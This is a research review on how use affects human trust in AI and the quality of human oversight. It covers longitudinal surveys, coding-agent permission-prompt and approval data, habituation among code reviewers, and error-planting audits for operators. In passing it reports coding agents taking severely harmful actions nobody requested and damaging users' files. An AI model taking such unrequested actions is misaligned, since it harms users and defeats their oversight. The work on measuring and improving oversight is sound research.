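In 2023 and 2024, public trust rose while programmers' approval fell. This may be because programmers more often find out when AI is wrong, or because the two surveys asked different questions of very different people. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show whether use affects people's views, and they recommend following the same individuals over time.

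### How a panel can test which came first

A panel can show whether a change in use comes before or after a change in trust. Researchers usually fit a cross-lagged model, which uses people's answers in one wave of the survey to predict their answers in the next. They test whether use predicts later trust and whether trust predicts later use.

In its simplest form, this model mixes changes within people with differences between them. The analyst uses her assistant a lot and trusts it a lot in every wave. Her high use in March could therefore appear to predict her high trust in May, when both are simply normal for her. A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model avoids this problem by estimating each person's usual level of use and trust and then analysing only her departures from those levels:

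trust departure next = a × trust departure now + b × use departure now

use departure next = c × use departure now + d × trust departure now

If b is positive, people who use an assistant more than usual trust it more than usual in the next wave. If d is positive, people who trust it more than usual use it more than usual in the next wave. If both are positive, use and trust reinforce each other.

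Suppose the analyst usually reads five summaries a day and rates her trust at 5.0 out of 7, while a colleague usually reads one and rates hers at 3.0. In March the analyst reads eight a day, and her trust is still 5.0. If b is 0.1, the model predicts that her trust in May will be 5.3 (5.0 + 0.1 × 3). If b is zero, it predicts 5.0. In either case, a one-time survey would find that the analyst uses the assistant more than her colleague does and trusts it more.

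The method removes only causes that don't change over time, such as temperament. If the analyst moved in February to a team whose filings suit the assistant better, the move might lead her to use it more in March and trust it more in May. A panel of established users who answer every two months would also miss trust that rises during the first week of use and then levels off. The assigned-use experiments handle changing causes better, because the researchers decide who uses an assistant more.

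### The Tübingen panel

The largest of these panels comes from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes six survey waves in the United States, about two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025. The first wave had 1,007 participants and the sixth had 434.

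In *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Ehrhardt describes how to use the panel to test which changes come first. In each wave, participants rated how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI assistant, how much they trusted it, and how willing they were to let AI make decisions or do particular tasks. Ehrhardt planned to test whether a person who finds her assistant more useful than usual trusts it more two months later, and whether a rise in her trust precedes a rise in willingness to delegate. He also planned to test whether losses affect people more than gains, as failures did for most participants in Guo and Yang's model.

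Ehrhardt's conference abstract describes these tests but gives no results, and Faller and colleagues list several analyses as still in progress. *Tool or Social Actor*, by Klein and Utz, reports a related result on credibility, which is close to a reliability judgment. The study analysed four waves, with 617 active users in the first and 485 in the last. In every wave, how credible people found AI was linked to whether they saw it as a tool or as a social actor. Enjoyment, perceived intelligence and the feeling of being with someone statistically accounted for that link.

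When Klein and Utz used a random-intercept cross-lagged model, however, they found no support for this chain of effects within individuals over time. This matters for the mere-exposure argument, which includes a step from liking to trust. People who enjoy AI more may also find it more credible, but these data do not show that growing enjoyment leads a person to find it more credible later. The effect could still exist but take days instead of months, or be too small to detect with about 500 people.

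### What happens when users leave

More than half of the Tübingen participants had left by the sixth wave, so dropout is a greater concern here than in most of the shorter experiments. Suppose a panel begins with 1,000 users, of whom 700 rate their trust at 5.5 and 300 rate it at 3.5, for an average of 4.9. If 200 of the less trusting users give up AI and leave the panel, the average rises by 0.35 points to 5.25, even though nobody's trust has changed.

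| | Trust 5.5 | Trust 3.5 | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 700 users | 300 users | 4.90 |
| Later wave | 700 users | 100 users | 5.25 |

Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only the people who answered both times, since those 800 also averaged 5.25 in the first wave. But that comparison can miss a fall in trust. If 200 users in another panel of 1,000 each lost two points of trust after their assistant made a serious mistake, and left before the next wave, average trust across all 1,000 would fall by 0.4 points even if the other 800 didn't change. The comparison would show no fall, because it would include only those 800. Within-person models have the same weakness, because they can't include changes that nobody measured.

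Dropout could greatly distort the results of the Tübingen panel. If the 573 people who left had started one point less trusting than the 434 who stayed, average trust would appear to rise by 0.57 points (573 / 1,007). Klein and Utz studied active users, so their analysis would exclude people who had given up AI, even if they kept answering the questions. These people matter most to the calibrated-trust account, because bad results may have made them stop.

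A podcast summary from WRKdefined reports that people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or to tell it personal information. The study it describes had six waves over ten months and more than 1,000 American participants, which matches the Tübingen panel. The reported decline was greatest for personally meaningful activities, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable. The summary is secondhand and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence, though worth following up.

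If the report is accurate, it is evidence against the idea that people generally rely on AI more as they use it. Dropout would probably make the evidence stronger by hiding some of the decline, because people who have lost interest in AI are more likely to leave. WRKdefined interprets the decline as calibration, but that would require evidence that people had previously delegated more than the AI's reliability justified. They could also delegate less because the novelty wore off.

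### Students over eight months

Use and trust fell together in a smaller panel. For *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption*, Polyportis (2024) surveyed 355 students in the Netherlands who had used ChatGPT for their studies, then invited them to answer again eight months later. The analysis included the 222 who replied and were still students. Their use fell from 3.67 to 3.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their trust fell from 3.84 to 3.08.

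Students also found ChatGPT less creepy after eight months, with ratings falling from 2.81 to 2.34, while their trust in it fell by three quarters of a point. If wariness fades with familiarity, the mere-exposure account would predict the drop in creepiness, but it would also predict a rise in trust. Polyportis suggests that students had grown more concerned about the reliability of ChatGPT's answers, or that public discussion had influenced them.

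Students whose trust fell more also tended to reduce their use more. This doesn't show which change came first, because both took place between the study's only two waves. A student may have lost trust and then stopped using ChatGPT, or stopped using it after her university restricted it and then lost interest and trust. Students did report much less control over whether they could use it (ratings fell from 4.93 to 3.50), and Polyportis suggests that new university rules may be the reason.

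Oddly, students who used ChatGPT more in the first survey tended to use it less in the second, with a correlation of −0.25. People's answers to the same question usually correlate positively over time, as trust ratings did in Ischen's experiment. The averages and test results that Polyportis reports imply that trust was also negatively correlated between the two surveys, at about −0.13, while creepiness and control were positively correlated, at about 0.39 and 0.33.

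The keenest students may have become the most disappointed, but the same pattern could arise if one survey's answers on use and trust were accidentally scored in reverse. Correcting such an error would turn both falls into rises if it was in the second survey, or make both falls larger if it was in the first. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so the study is weak evidence that trust fell.

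### Users who move in opposite directions

Researchers followed 875 store managers working with an AI system and found signs that the managers were splitting into two groups. Those who recognised the AI's capability were very willing to delegate to it and worked with it more over time, while others reduced its role.

The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each manager is in one of a few unobserved states, such as high or low willingness to delegate. They estimated these states, and the chance of moving between them, from what managers did. This let them distinguish a temporary change in behavior from a lasting change in willingness to delegate. A manager who rejects one recommendation may still be in the high state, whereas a long series of rejections suggests a move to the low one.

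Managers kept assessing the AI's performance. Their assessments affected their willingness to delegate, which in turn affected how capable they judged the AI to be. This resembles the loop Lee and See described, in which people who use automation see it work and people who avoid it do not. If exposure alone raised trust, managers who kept working with the AI should all have come to trust it more.

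Managers who were more willing to delegate to the AI also tended to perform better. Delegation may have improved their results, or better managers may have been quicker to recognise good advice. The AI may also have worked better in some stores than in others. In that case, the managers who delegated more and those who delegated less could both have trusted it as much as its reliability in their stores warranted.

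Opposite changes also appeared in a much smaller study, *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway to use My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, however they liked for four weeks. The participants had little earlier experience with it. The study included three rounds of open questions, and 25 participants completed all three.

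Some participants found talking to the chatbot more natural over time and discovered new uses for it. Others became more critical when they noticed inaccurate answers, advertising or a lack of openness about their data. Several planned to stop using it. One participant said after a month that the threshold for asking it questions had dropped, which describes easier use but not necessarily greater trust.

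Participants' expectations affected their judgments. Those who used My AI as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who treated it as a social chatbot were more tolerant of imprecise answers. One man praised its carbonara recipe, which he could judge by eating the dish. Another said he used it only for ideas because he could not verify what it told him. Landerberg and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and did not measure trust on a numerical scale, so the study shows how trust can change but not how often each change occurs.

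### Daily use despite doubts about accuracy

People may also keep using AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. In an ethnographic study of how 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore used AI chatbots every day, participants consistently said that long-term use made them feel more capable of acting for themselves. These perceived gains often influenced their use more than concerns about the chatbot's accuracy, reliability or consistency.

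The analyst might likewise know that some summaries are wrong but value covering five companies in the time she once needed for one. She would then rely heavily on the assistant even though her trust had not grown. If she consciously weighed that benefit against the risk of error, her reliance would be a choice rather than a habit, but none of these surveys and panels included a habit scale to distinguish the two.

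The researchers caution that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting ability or better results. An analyst who covers five companies may feel more productive even if errors in the assistant's summaries outweigh the time she saves. Her sense of achievement would then be another poor guide to how reliable the assistant is.

The study included only daily users, so it left out people who had tried a chatbot, found too many errors and given it up. Concerns about accuracy may have decided whether those people kept using it. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people before they start using an assistant and keep surveying them after they stop.

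## Usage records and approval decisions in deployed coding agents

Surveys depend on what users remember and choose to report, whereas a company that runs a coding agent can record each action its users approve, refuse or interrupt. These records cover people doing their own work, often over hundreds of sessions. But they contain no trust ratings and rarely include an independent judgment of whether an action was safe.

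### What a permission prompt records

A permission prompt shows the user an action proposed by the agent, such as running a command, which the user can allow or refuse. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, needs approval before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that its agent, Codex, can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. An approval policy controls when Codex must stop and get the user's approval.

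A programmer who clicks "allow" relies on the agent but doesn't necessarily trust it, since she may have read the command and seen that it was harmless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions. One said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". He also described having three hours to deliver some work and not reading anything the agent wrote. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

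Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A user could read such a prompt carefully and still approve something harmful.

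### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping, and users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

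Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interruptions partly support this interpretation. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. But 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean the user was watching for mistakes.

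The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions are rare relative to the number of actions. A typical session has about four turns of roughly ten actions each, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If users interrupt 9% of turns, the chance of at least one interruption in four turns is 31% (1 − 0.91⁴). In the other 69% of sessions, about 40 actions would go ahead uninterrupted.

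The move to automatic approval probably does not explain the whole rise in interruptions. If each approval method had a fixed interruption rate, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns when approving automatically and 1% when approving by hand for the average to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rose from 20% to 40% of sessions. A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else may have contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

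The figures also don't show that individual users changed their behaviour. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favoured automatic approval from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it. Everyone begins with manual approval, so use of the automatic setting can also grow simply because people discover it.

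Users could also be supervising Claude Code less because it performs better. Among Anthropic staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The calibrated-trust account predicts that users will supervise less as performance improves, but they would also have fewer reasons to intervene even if they watched just as closely.

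In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave agents more freedom took more care elsewhere, as would be expected if experienced users had replaced approvals with other kinds of supervision. They compared the freedom developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with how often those developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more freedom also approved actions without close review more often. In another 110 comparisons, more freedom never went with greater use of safeguards. Still, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Both readings of the Claude Code data may therefore be right, each for different users or for the same user at different times.

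### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

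A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users trust an agent before judging its reliability, because even a careful user approves nearly every prompt if nearly all of them are safe. OpenAI's records suggest that they are, since an automated reviewer approved about 99% of Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Claude Code users who approve 97% of prompts are, if anything, refusing more often than that reviewer did, though the two products require approval for different actions.

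The gap in approval between permission prompts and plans is more informative. Permission prompts can appear dozens of times a day in much the same form, and the user responds with the same click, conditions that favor forming a habit. A plan is longer and differs each time, so it should trigger an automatic response less easily. Mere exposure explains the gap less well than habit does, because if familiarity had made users trust the agent in general, they should accept its plans readily too.

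But people may reject a plan in order to refine it. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed in June, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. A safe plan may still not be what the user wants, whereas a command usually carries out something she has already requested. If plans need correction more often than commands do, a user with calibrated trust would also reject them more often. Anthropic published only overall rates, which don't show whether the same users reject fewer prompts as they gain experience but continue to reject plans at the same rate.

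Wu and colleagues found a similar gap within the same people. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, which was not a significant difference. A single level of trust in the agent is hard to reconcile with some developers checking its code carefully but not its actions. Some may assume that their code review will catch any problem, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

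By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking for approval. Most of these rules were broad: 43% of users had one that covered whole programming languages, such as any Python program, and 5% allowed every command. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed all commands beginning with "python".

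Writing such a rule is a deliberate choice, even if irritation prompted it. It isn't strictly a habit, since the user decides once and then has nothing to click. The rules also make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because they exclude many commands that users would have approved without thinking.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

To find out how carefully people read prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

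The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fall accounts for few of the failures. If the early rate had held throughout, about 179 testers (0.17 × 1,053) would have refused the command instead of 143. The extra 36 are only 4% of the 910 who approved it. Most of the failures therefore came from scrutiny that was already low early in the session. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also relied heavily on an assistant from the first conversation. Professional testers may have clicked through many similar prompts before the study, and so could have arrived with a habit.

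Whether the fall can be attributed to repetition depends on how Anthropic timed the dangerous command. The company says the command appeared "partway through each session" but does not say that it chose the moment at random. Each tester saw one such command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. If the command appeared after a fixed time, for example, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then.

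Suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hurried ones refuse 2%, regardless of how many prompts they have seen. If five sixths of the people tested early are careful, but only one sixth of those tested late are, the refusal rate falls from 17% to 5% without anyone becoming less careful. Randomly assigning testers to see the command after, say, 10 or 60 prompts would largely prevent this.

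If repetition did reduce scrutiny, habit is one possible reason, because users answered similar prompts with the same click each time. But a single session is a short time to form a habit, since Lally's volunteers typically needed about two months. Fatigue or divided attention could reduce scrutiny faster, as in Parasuraman's flight simulator, where people missed more failures after about 20 minutes.

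The testers may also have learned that most prompts were safe. In Guo and Yang's running count, someone who starts by expecting one prompt in ten to be harmful (a = 9, b = 1) expects one in 60 after 50 safe ones. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, it is worthwhile at first when missing a harmful command would mean losing more than 100 seconds. After 50 safe prompts, it is worthwhile only when the loss would exceed ten minutes. A dangerous command in a programmer's own project could easily do that much damage, but the testers had less reason to read because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose.

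Mere exposure could have contributed if the testers came to trust the agent more during the session, but Anthropic reported no trust ratings. A break halfway through would help identify fatigue, because rest should restore attention without changing what testers believe about the prompts.

Programmers' own accounts fit more than one explanation. In a survey that followed Salerno and colleagues' interviews, 33.6% of 107 respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less after it had performed reliably. One interviewee worried about permissions until he noticed that the requests were all similar, and then "stopped caring". He could have formed a habit or drawn a reasonable conclusion from what he had seen. Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than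 other requests.

People refuse far more often when unwanted actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. An artificial setting with nothing at stake therefore does not by itself make people approve nearly everything.

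Anthropic's testers may have done so much worse partly because the dangerous command was rare. But Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and the session was short. Another 44 participants saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved the other eight actions, and they blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. At least in a session this short, fewer prompts did not make people more careful.

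Users also approve harmful actions in real projects, not only as paid testers. Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Flagged sessions are not typical, so this figure does not show how often users make such mistakes.

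Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated reviewer, which it was making the default for many customers, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. In February it had described experienced users' reduced use of permission prompts as a change in strategy, and in August it described approvals as often reflexive. Both interpretations favour a product with fewer prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an outside commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests make people careless but calls for more independent confirmation of the company's wider safety claims.

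### Reviews of agents' code over seven months

The best independent record covers reviews of finished code. Coding agents submit changes to public software projects as pull requests, which a human reviewer can approve, send back or only comment on. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Between the earlier and later periods of each person's reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%.

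The comparison follows the same people, so it shows how individuals changed, which the Claude Code figures do not. A general rise in leniency is unlikely to explain the change, because approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last. People whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely come to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as thoroughly.

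Comments are a poor measure of how carefully reviewers read code, however, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to change. Better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. The agents all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. The typical pull request did not get smaller, which suggests the work wasn't getting easier, but code of the same length can contain fewer mistakes.

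When Yu and colleagues analysed each reviewer separately, approval depended more on how many reviews the person had done than on the date. This is some evidence that improving code isn't the whole explanation, since updates reach experienced and inexperienced reviewers at the same time. But the code could also improve as reviewers gain experience, if their team learns to give its agents clearer instructions.

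Workload may also affect how closely people review code. The median time between an agent submitting a pull request and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. That includes time in the queue, so it does not show that reviewers read more slowly. If a growing backlog led them to approve code more quickly once they reached it, they would have scrutinized it less without any change in trust, and possibly without forming a habit.

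## What each account implies for people who oversee the systems they use

Programmers usually approve an agent's actions while doing other work, but for some people reviewing AI output is the whole job. Suppose an operator at a public benefits office reviews 200 recommendations from a claims-assessment AI in each eight-hour day, which leaves just under two and a half minutes for each. After a year she approves nearly all of them and feels sure that the system is safe. Her manager has to decide how much to rely on her confidence and whether to change the way she works, and the three accounts have different implications for what he should do.

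### Asking people who do not use the system every day

If mere exposure raised the operator's trust, her confidence mostly reflects how often she has seen the system's output, so her manager would learn little by asking her whether the system is safe. He should ask people who do not use it daily. They could decide a random sample of claims from the files before looking at what the system recommended.

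This is slow, since a sample of 20 claims takes nearly seven hours if a full decision takes 20 minutes. Outsiders may also miss errors that the operator would catch, such as a mistake that one local employer often makes on its forms. They may not start out neutral either. Participants in Jones's experiments readily followed an assistant from the first conversation, which is a reason to have outsiders decide before they see the recommendation. Outsiders who came back every week would also become familiar with the system.

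There is little direct evidence that mere exposure raises trust in AI, so that possibility alone hardly justifies the expense. But an operator's feelings about her work can be a poor guide to its quality for other reasons. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (Fan and Chang, 2026) found almost no correlation (r = 0.015) between students' satisfaction with their own work and how many errors they found in an AI-written report. Fan and Chang did not ask the students how many errors they thought they had missed, and a direct question might have produced better answers.

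### What a record without errors shows

The operator could point to her record instead of her feelings. Suppose she has noticed no errors in her last 300 outputs, a day and a half of work. If a fraction p of outputs contained an error that she would notice, the chance of her noticing none in 300 would be (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

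Her record therefore makes it unlikely that more than about 1% of outputs contain errors she would notice. The system may make many more errors that she would not notice. If she notices only a quarter of them, the bound on the true error rate is four times as high:

0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04

At an error rate of 4%, the system would make eight errors a day, and she would approve six of them.

A longer record helps only with errors she can notice. After 3,000 outputs without a noticed error, the bound falls to 0.1% for noticed errors and 0.4% for all errors, provided the system has not changed and she notices a quarter of the errors of each kind. But she might notice every wrong date of birth and no misread medical reports, because she does not open the reports. She could then go a year without noticing an error and still not know how often the system misreads them.

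### Planting errors to measure what operators notice

To find out what share of errors the operator notices, her manager could plant some. Airports already test security screeners this way. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real bags, record whether the screener spots each one, and give the screener immediate feedback.

The number of planted errors needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a detection rate near 50% and a margin of error of ten percentage points, the usual formula gives:

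n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

Here 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. A margin of five points would take four times as many, or 384.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added test images to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the operator would see about six planted errors a day, and her manager would have 96 results after just over three weeks. If the operator caught 24 of them, her detection rate would be 25%, with a margin of about nine points either way. The bound on the system's true error rate would then lie between 3% and 6%, rather than at exactly 4%.

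Buser and colleagues asked how many images it takes to tell better screeners from worse ones. Their reliability score measures how consistent a test is, not how often a system is right. A reliability score of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The number rose because the screeners scored higher, which left smaller differences between them. A reliability score of 0.9, which is advisable if the results could affect someone's job, required between 357 and 728 images.

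Screeners' scores on the test images predicted how well they found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items. For screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the test images, the odds of finding the smuggled item were about one and a half times as high. But screeners found a larger share of the test images than of the smuggled items, so the images were easier. An operator's score on planted errors would probably also overstate how well she catches real ones, since whoever invents the errors will think of the obvious kinds first.

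Planted errors may also improve the operator's performance. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and if 1% of outputs are wrong, she encounters only two errors a day. Six planted errors would raise that to eight, and she would learn immediately which of the six she had missed.

The drawbacks are considerable. Someone has to write roughly 120 convincing errors a month and make sure that none of them affects a real claim. Operators may also learn to recognise the fakes. Screeners who rated a sample of airport test images judged that 24% had visible artefacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether scores rose over the four years because screeners got better or because they had seen the images before. They also warn that screeners who meet threats only as test images may assume that a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contains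 no test image.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives them a reason to flag too much. Someone who flagged every bag would find every test image. So the manager would also have to count how often the operator rejects correct outputs.

### Fewer decisions

If the operator approves claims out of habit, telling her to be careful should have little effect. She may agree with a banner that says "AI can make mistakes" and still click "approve", because seeing the screen triggers the click. A banner that appears on every claim becomes part of that familiar screen. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Most of the experiments behind that conclusion lasted only hours, so although they show that warnings are weak, they don't show that habit is the reason.

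The alternative is to change the task, for example by giving the operator fewer claims to review. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, notes that people's performance often declines within 30 minutes when they watch for rare targets. It cites a study of airport screeners in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

An operator who reviews fewer claims may catch more errors, depending on which claims she still sees. Suppose the system makes eight errors in 200 claims, and she catches two of them at her current pace. Her office then lets 160 claims through automatically. She now has 12 minutes for each of the other 40 and catches three quarters of the errors among them.

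| How the office picks the 40 claims | Errors among them | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, she reviews all 200 | 8 | 2 |
| By risk, and the selection works fairly well | 5 | 3.75 |
| At random | 1.6 | 1.2 |

If the claims were selected at random, she would catch fewer errors than before, even though she worked much more carefully. If the AI system selected them, perhaps by sending her those it rated as uncertain, she would never see the errors it made with high confidence. Giving people fewer decisions may not make them more careful, and it did not in Yan's short experiment.

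### Judging whole outputs and answering first

What the operator decides may matter as much as how often she decides. Fan and Chang tested several ways of dividing work between students and AI. They randomly assigned 744 undergraduates at a Chinese university to four groups, which each wrote four reports over four weeks. The following week, the 639 who remained searched an AI-written report for 12 planted errors, such as invented references and conclusions that contradicted the data. They could not use AI for this test.

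| What students had practised | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Evaluating and revising a whole AI draft | 61% |
| Revising their own draft after the AI evaluated it | 53% |
| Accepting or rejecting the AI's changes to their own draft | 51% |
| Writing without AI | 51% |

Practice in evaluating whole drafts improved error detection by about 1.2 errors out of 12, but practice in accepting or rejecting changes did not, even though students had to give a reason for each decision. Accepting or rejecting changes is the closest of the four tasks to the operator's job, or to answering a coding agent's permission prompts. Fan and Chang suggest that these students never had to search for problems, because the AI had already picked out what to change. But the groups also differed in other ways, including how much AI-written text they read, so the experiment does not establish that searching made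 the difference.

Students did not always do the evaluating themselves, even when instructed to. Those who worked on whole AI drafts could consult the AI, and in 28% of their requests, on average, they asked it to make the judgment for them. Students with a stronger tendency to depend on AI did this more. Across all four groups, students found about four percentage points fewer of the errors for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of dependence. An operator with access to a chatbot could likewise paste in a claim and ask whether the recommendation is right.

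The students who accepted or rejected changes had to use a form that gave them no access to the AI, so they had to decide for themselves, but this did not teach them to find errors. For the operator, this suggests setting aside some claims each day for a full diagnosis, in which she has to say what, if anything, is wrong with the recommendation and point to the evidence in the file.

Another option is to make the overseer enter her own decision before she sees the system's. Fan and Chang describe earlier research in which this kind of design reduced overreliance, though participants disliked it and found it took effort. People can still be persuaded after giving a first answer. Jones's participants had all answered before they talked to the assistant, and many changed their minds.

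Answering first also takes time. If the operator decided ten randomly chosen claims a day from scratch, at 20 minutes each, she would have about a minute and a half for each of the other 190. She could also turn the new step into a habit by typing "approve" every time, and she would usually be right. Her manager could detect this by comparing her first answers with the outside assessors' decisions on the same claims.

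### Showing operators how their decisions turned out

On the calibrated-trust account, the operator may approve nearly everything because nobody has told her which approvals were wrong, not because she is careless or acting out of habit. In Jones's experiments, people's reliance depended on the assistant's accuracy only when they saw the correct answers. The operator's manager should therefore give her regular feedback on her approvals.

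Random audits are the most direct source of evidence about the errors a reviewer misses. If six of her roughly 200 daily approvals are wrong, or about 3%, an audit of 20 approvals a week would find about five errors in eight weeks. That is enough to show her that she misses errors, but it's a slow way to learn which kinds.

Results that arrive later, such as appeals, take less work to collect but can mislead operators. People whose claims the office wrongly refuses have a reason to appeal, but people it wrongly pays do not. An operator who learned only from appeals would conclude that the system is too strict and might approve payments even more readily.

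She also needs to know when the developer updates the model, because her experience with the old version may no longer apply. She can't learn from a notice alone whether the new version is better or worse, and if notices arrive every week and she sees no effect, she will probably stop reading them. An audit after each update would be more useful, though it detects only large changes. If the old version was right 96% of the time, she would expect four errors in 100 audited outputs. A fall to 90% would raise that to ten, which would be noticeable, but a fall to 94% would raise it only to six, which could easily be chance.

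Operators can also see failures before they start the job. In the training experiment by Bahner and colleagues, some participants watched the automated aid miss two of ten faults, while others were only warned that it might fail. In the later test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one without any alarm. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures.

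By the next missed fault the difference had almost disappeared (22% and 18%), perhaps because the others had learned the same lesson from one failure on the job. This fits the calibrated-trust account well. However, the groups had only about ten people each, and because the test took place on the same day as the training, it does not show whether the lesson would last for months.

The training also had a narrow effect. Seeing missed faults did not help people reject a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of them accepted it. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, participants who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault. The operator's training would therefore have to include each kind of error that matters, such as wrong amounts, misread reports and missing documents. Her trainers can include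 only the kinds they know about, and a new version of the model may make different errors.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns overseers like her. It covers high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, detect unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their own possible automation bias.

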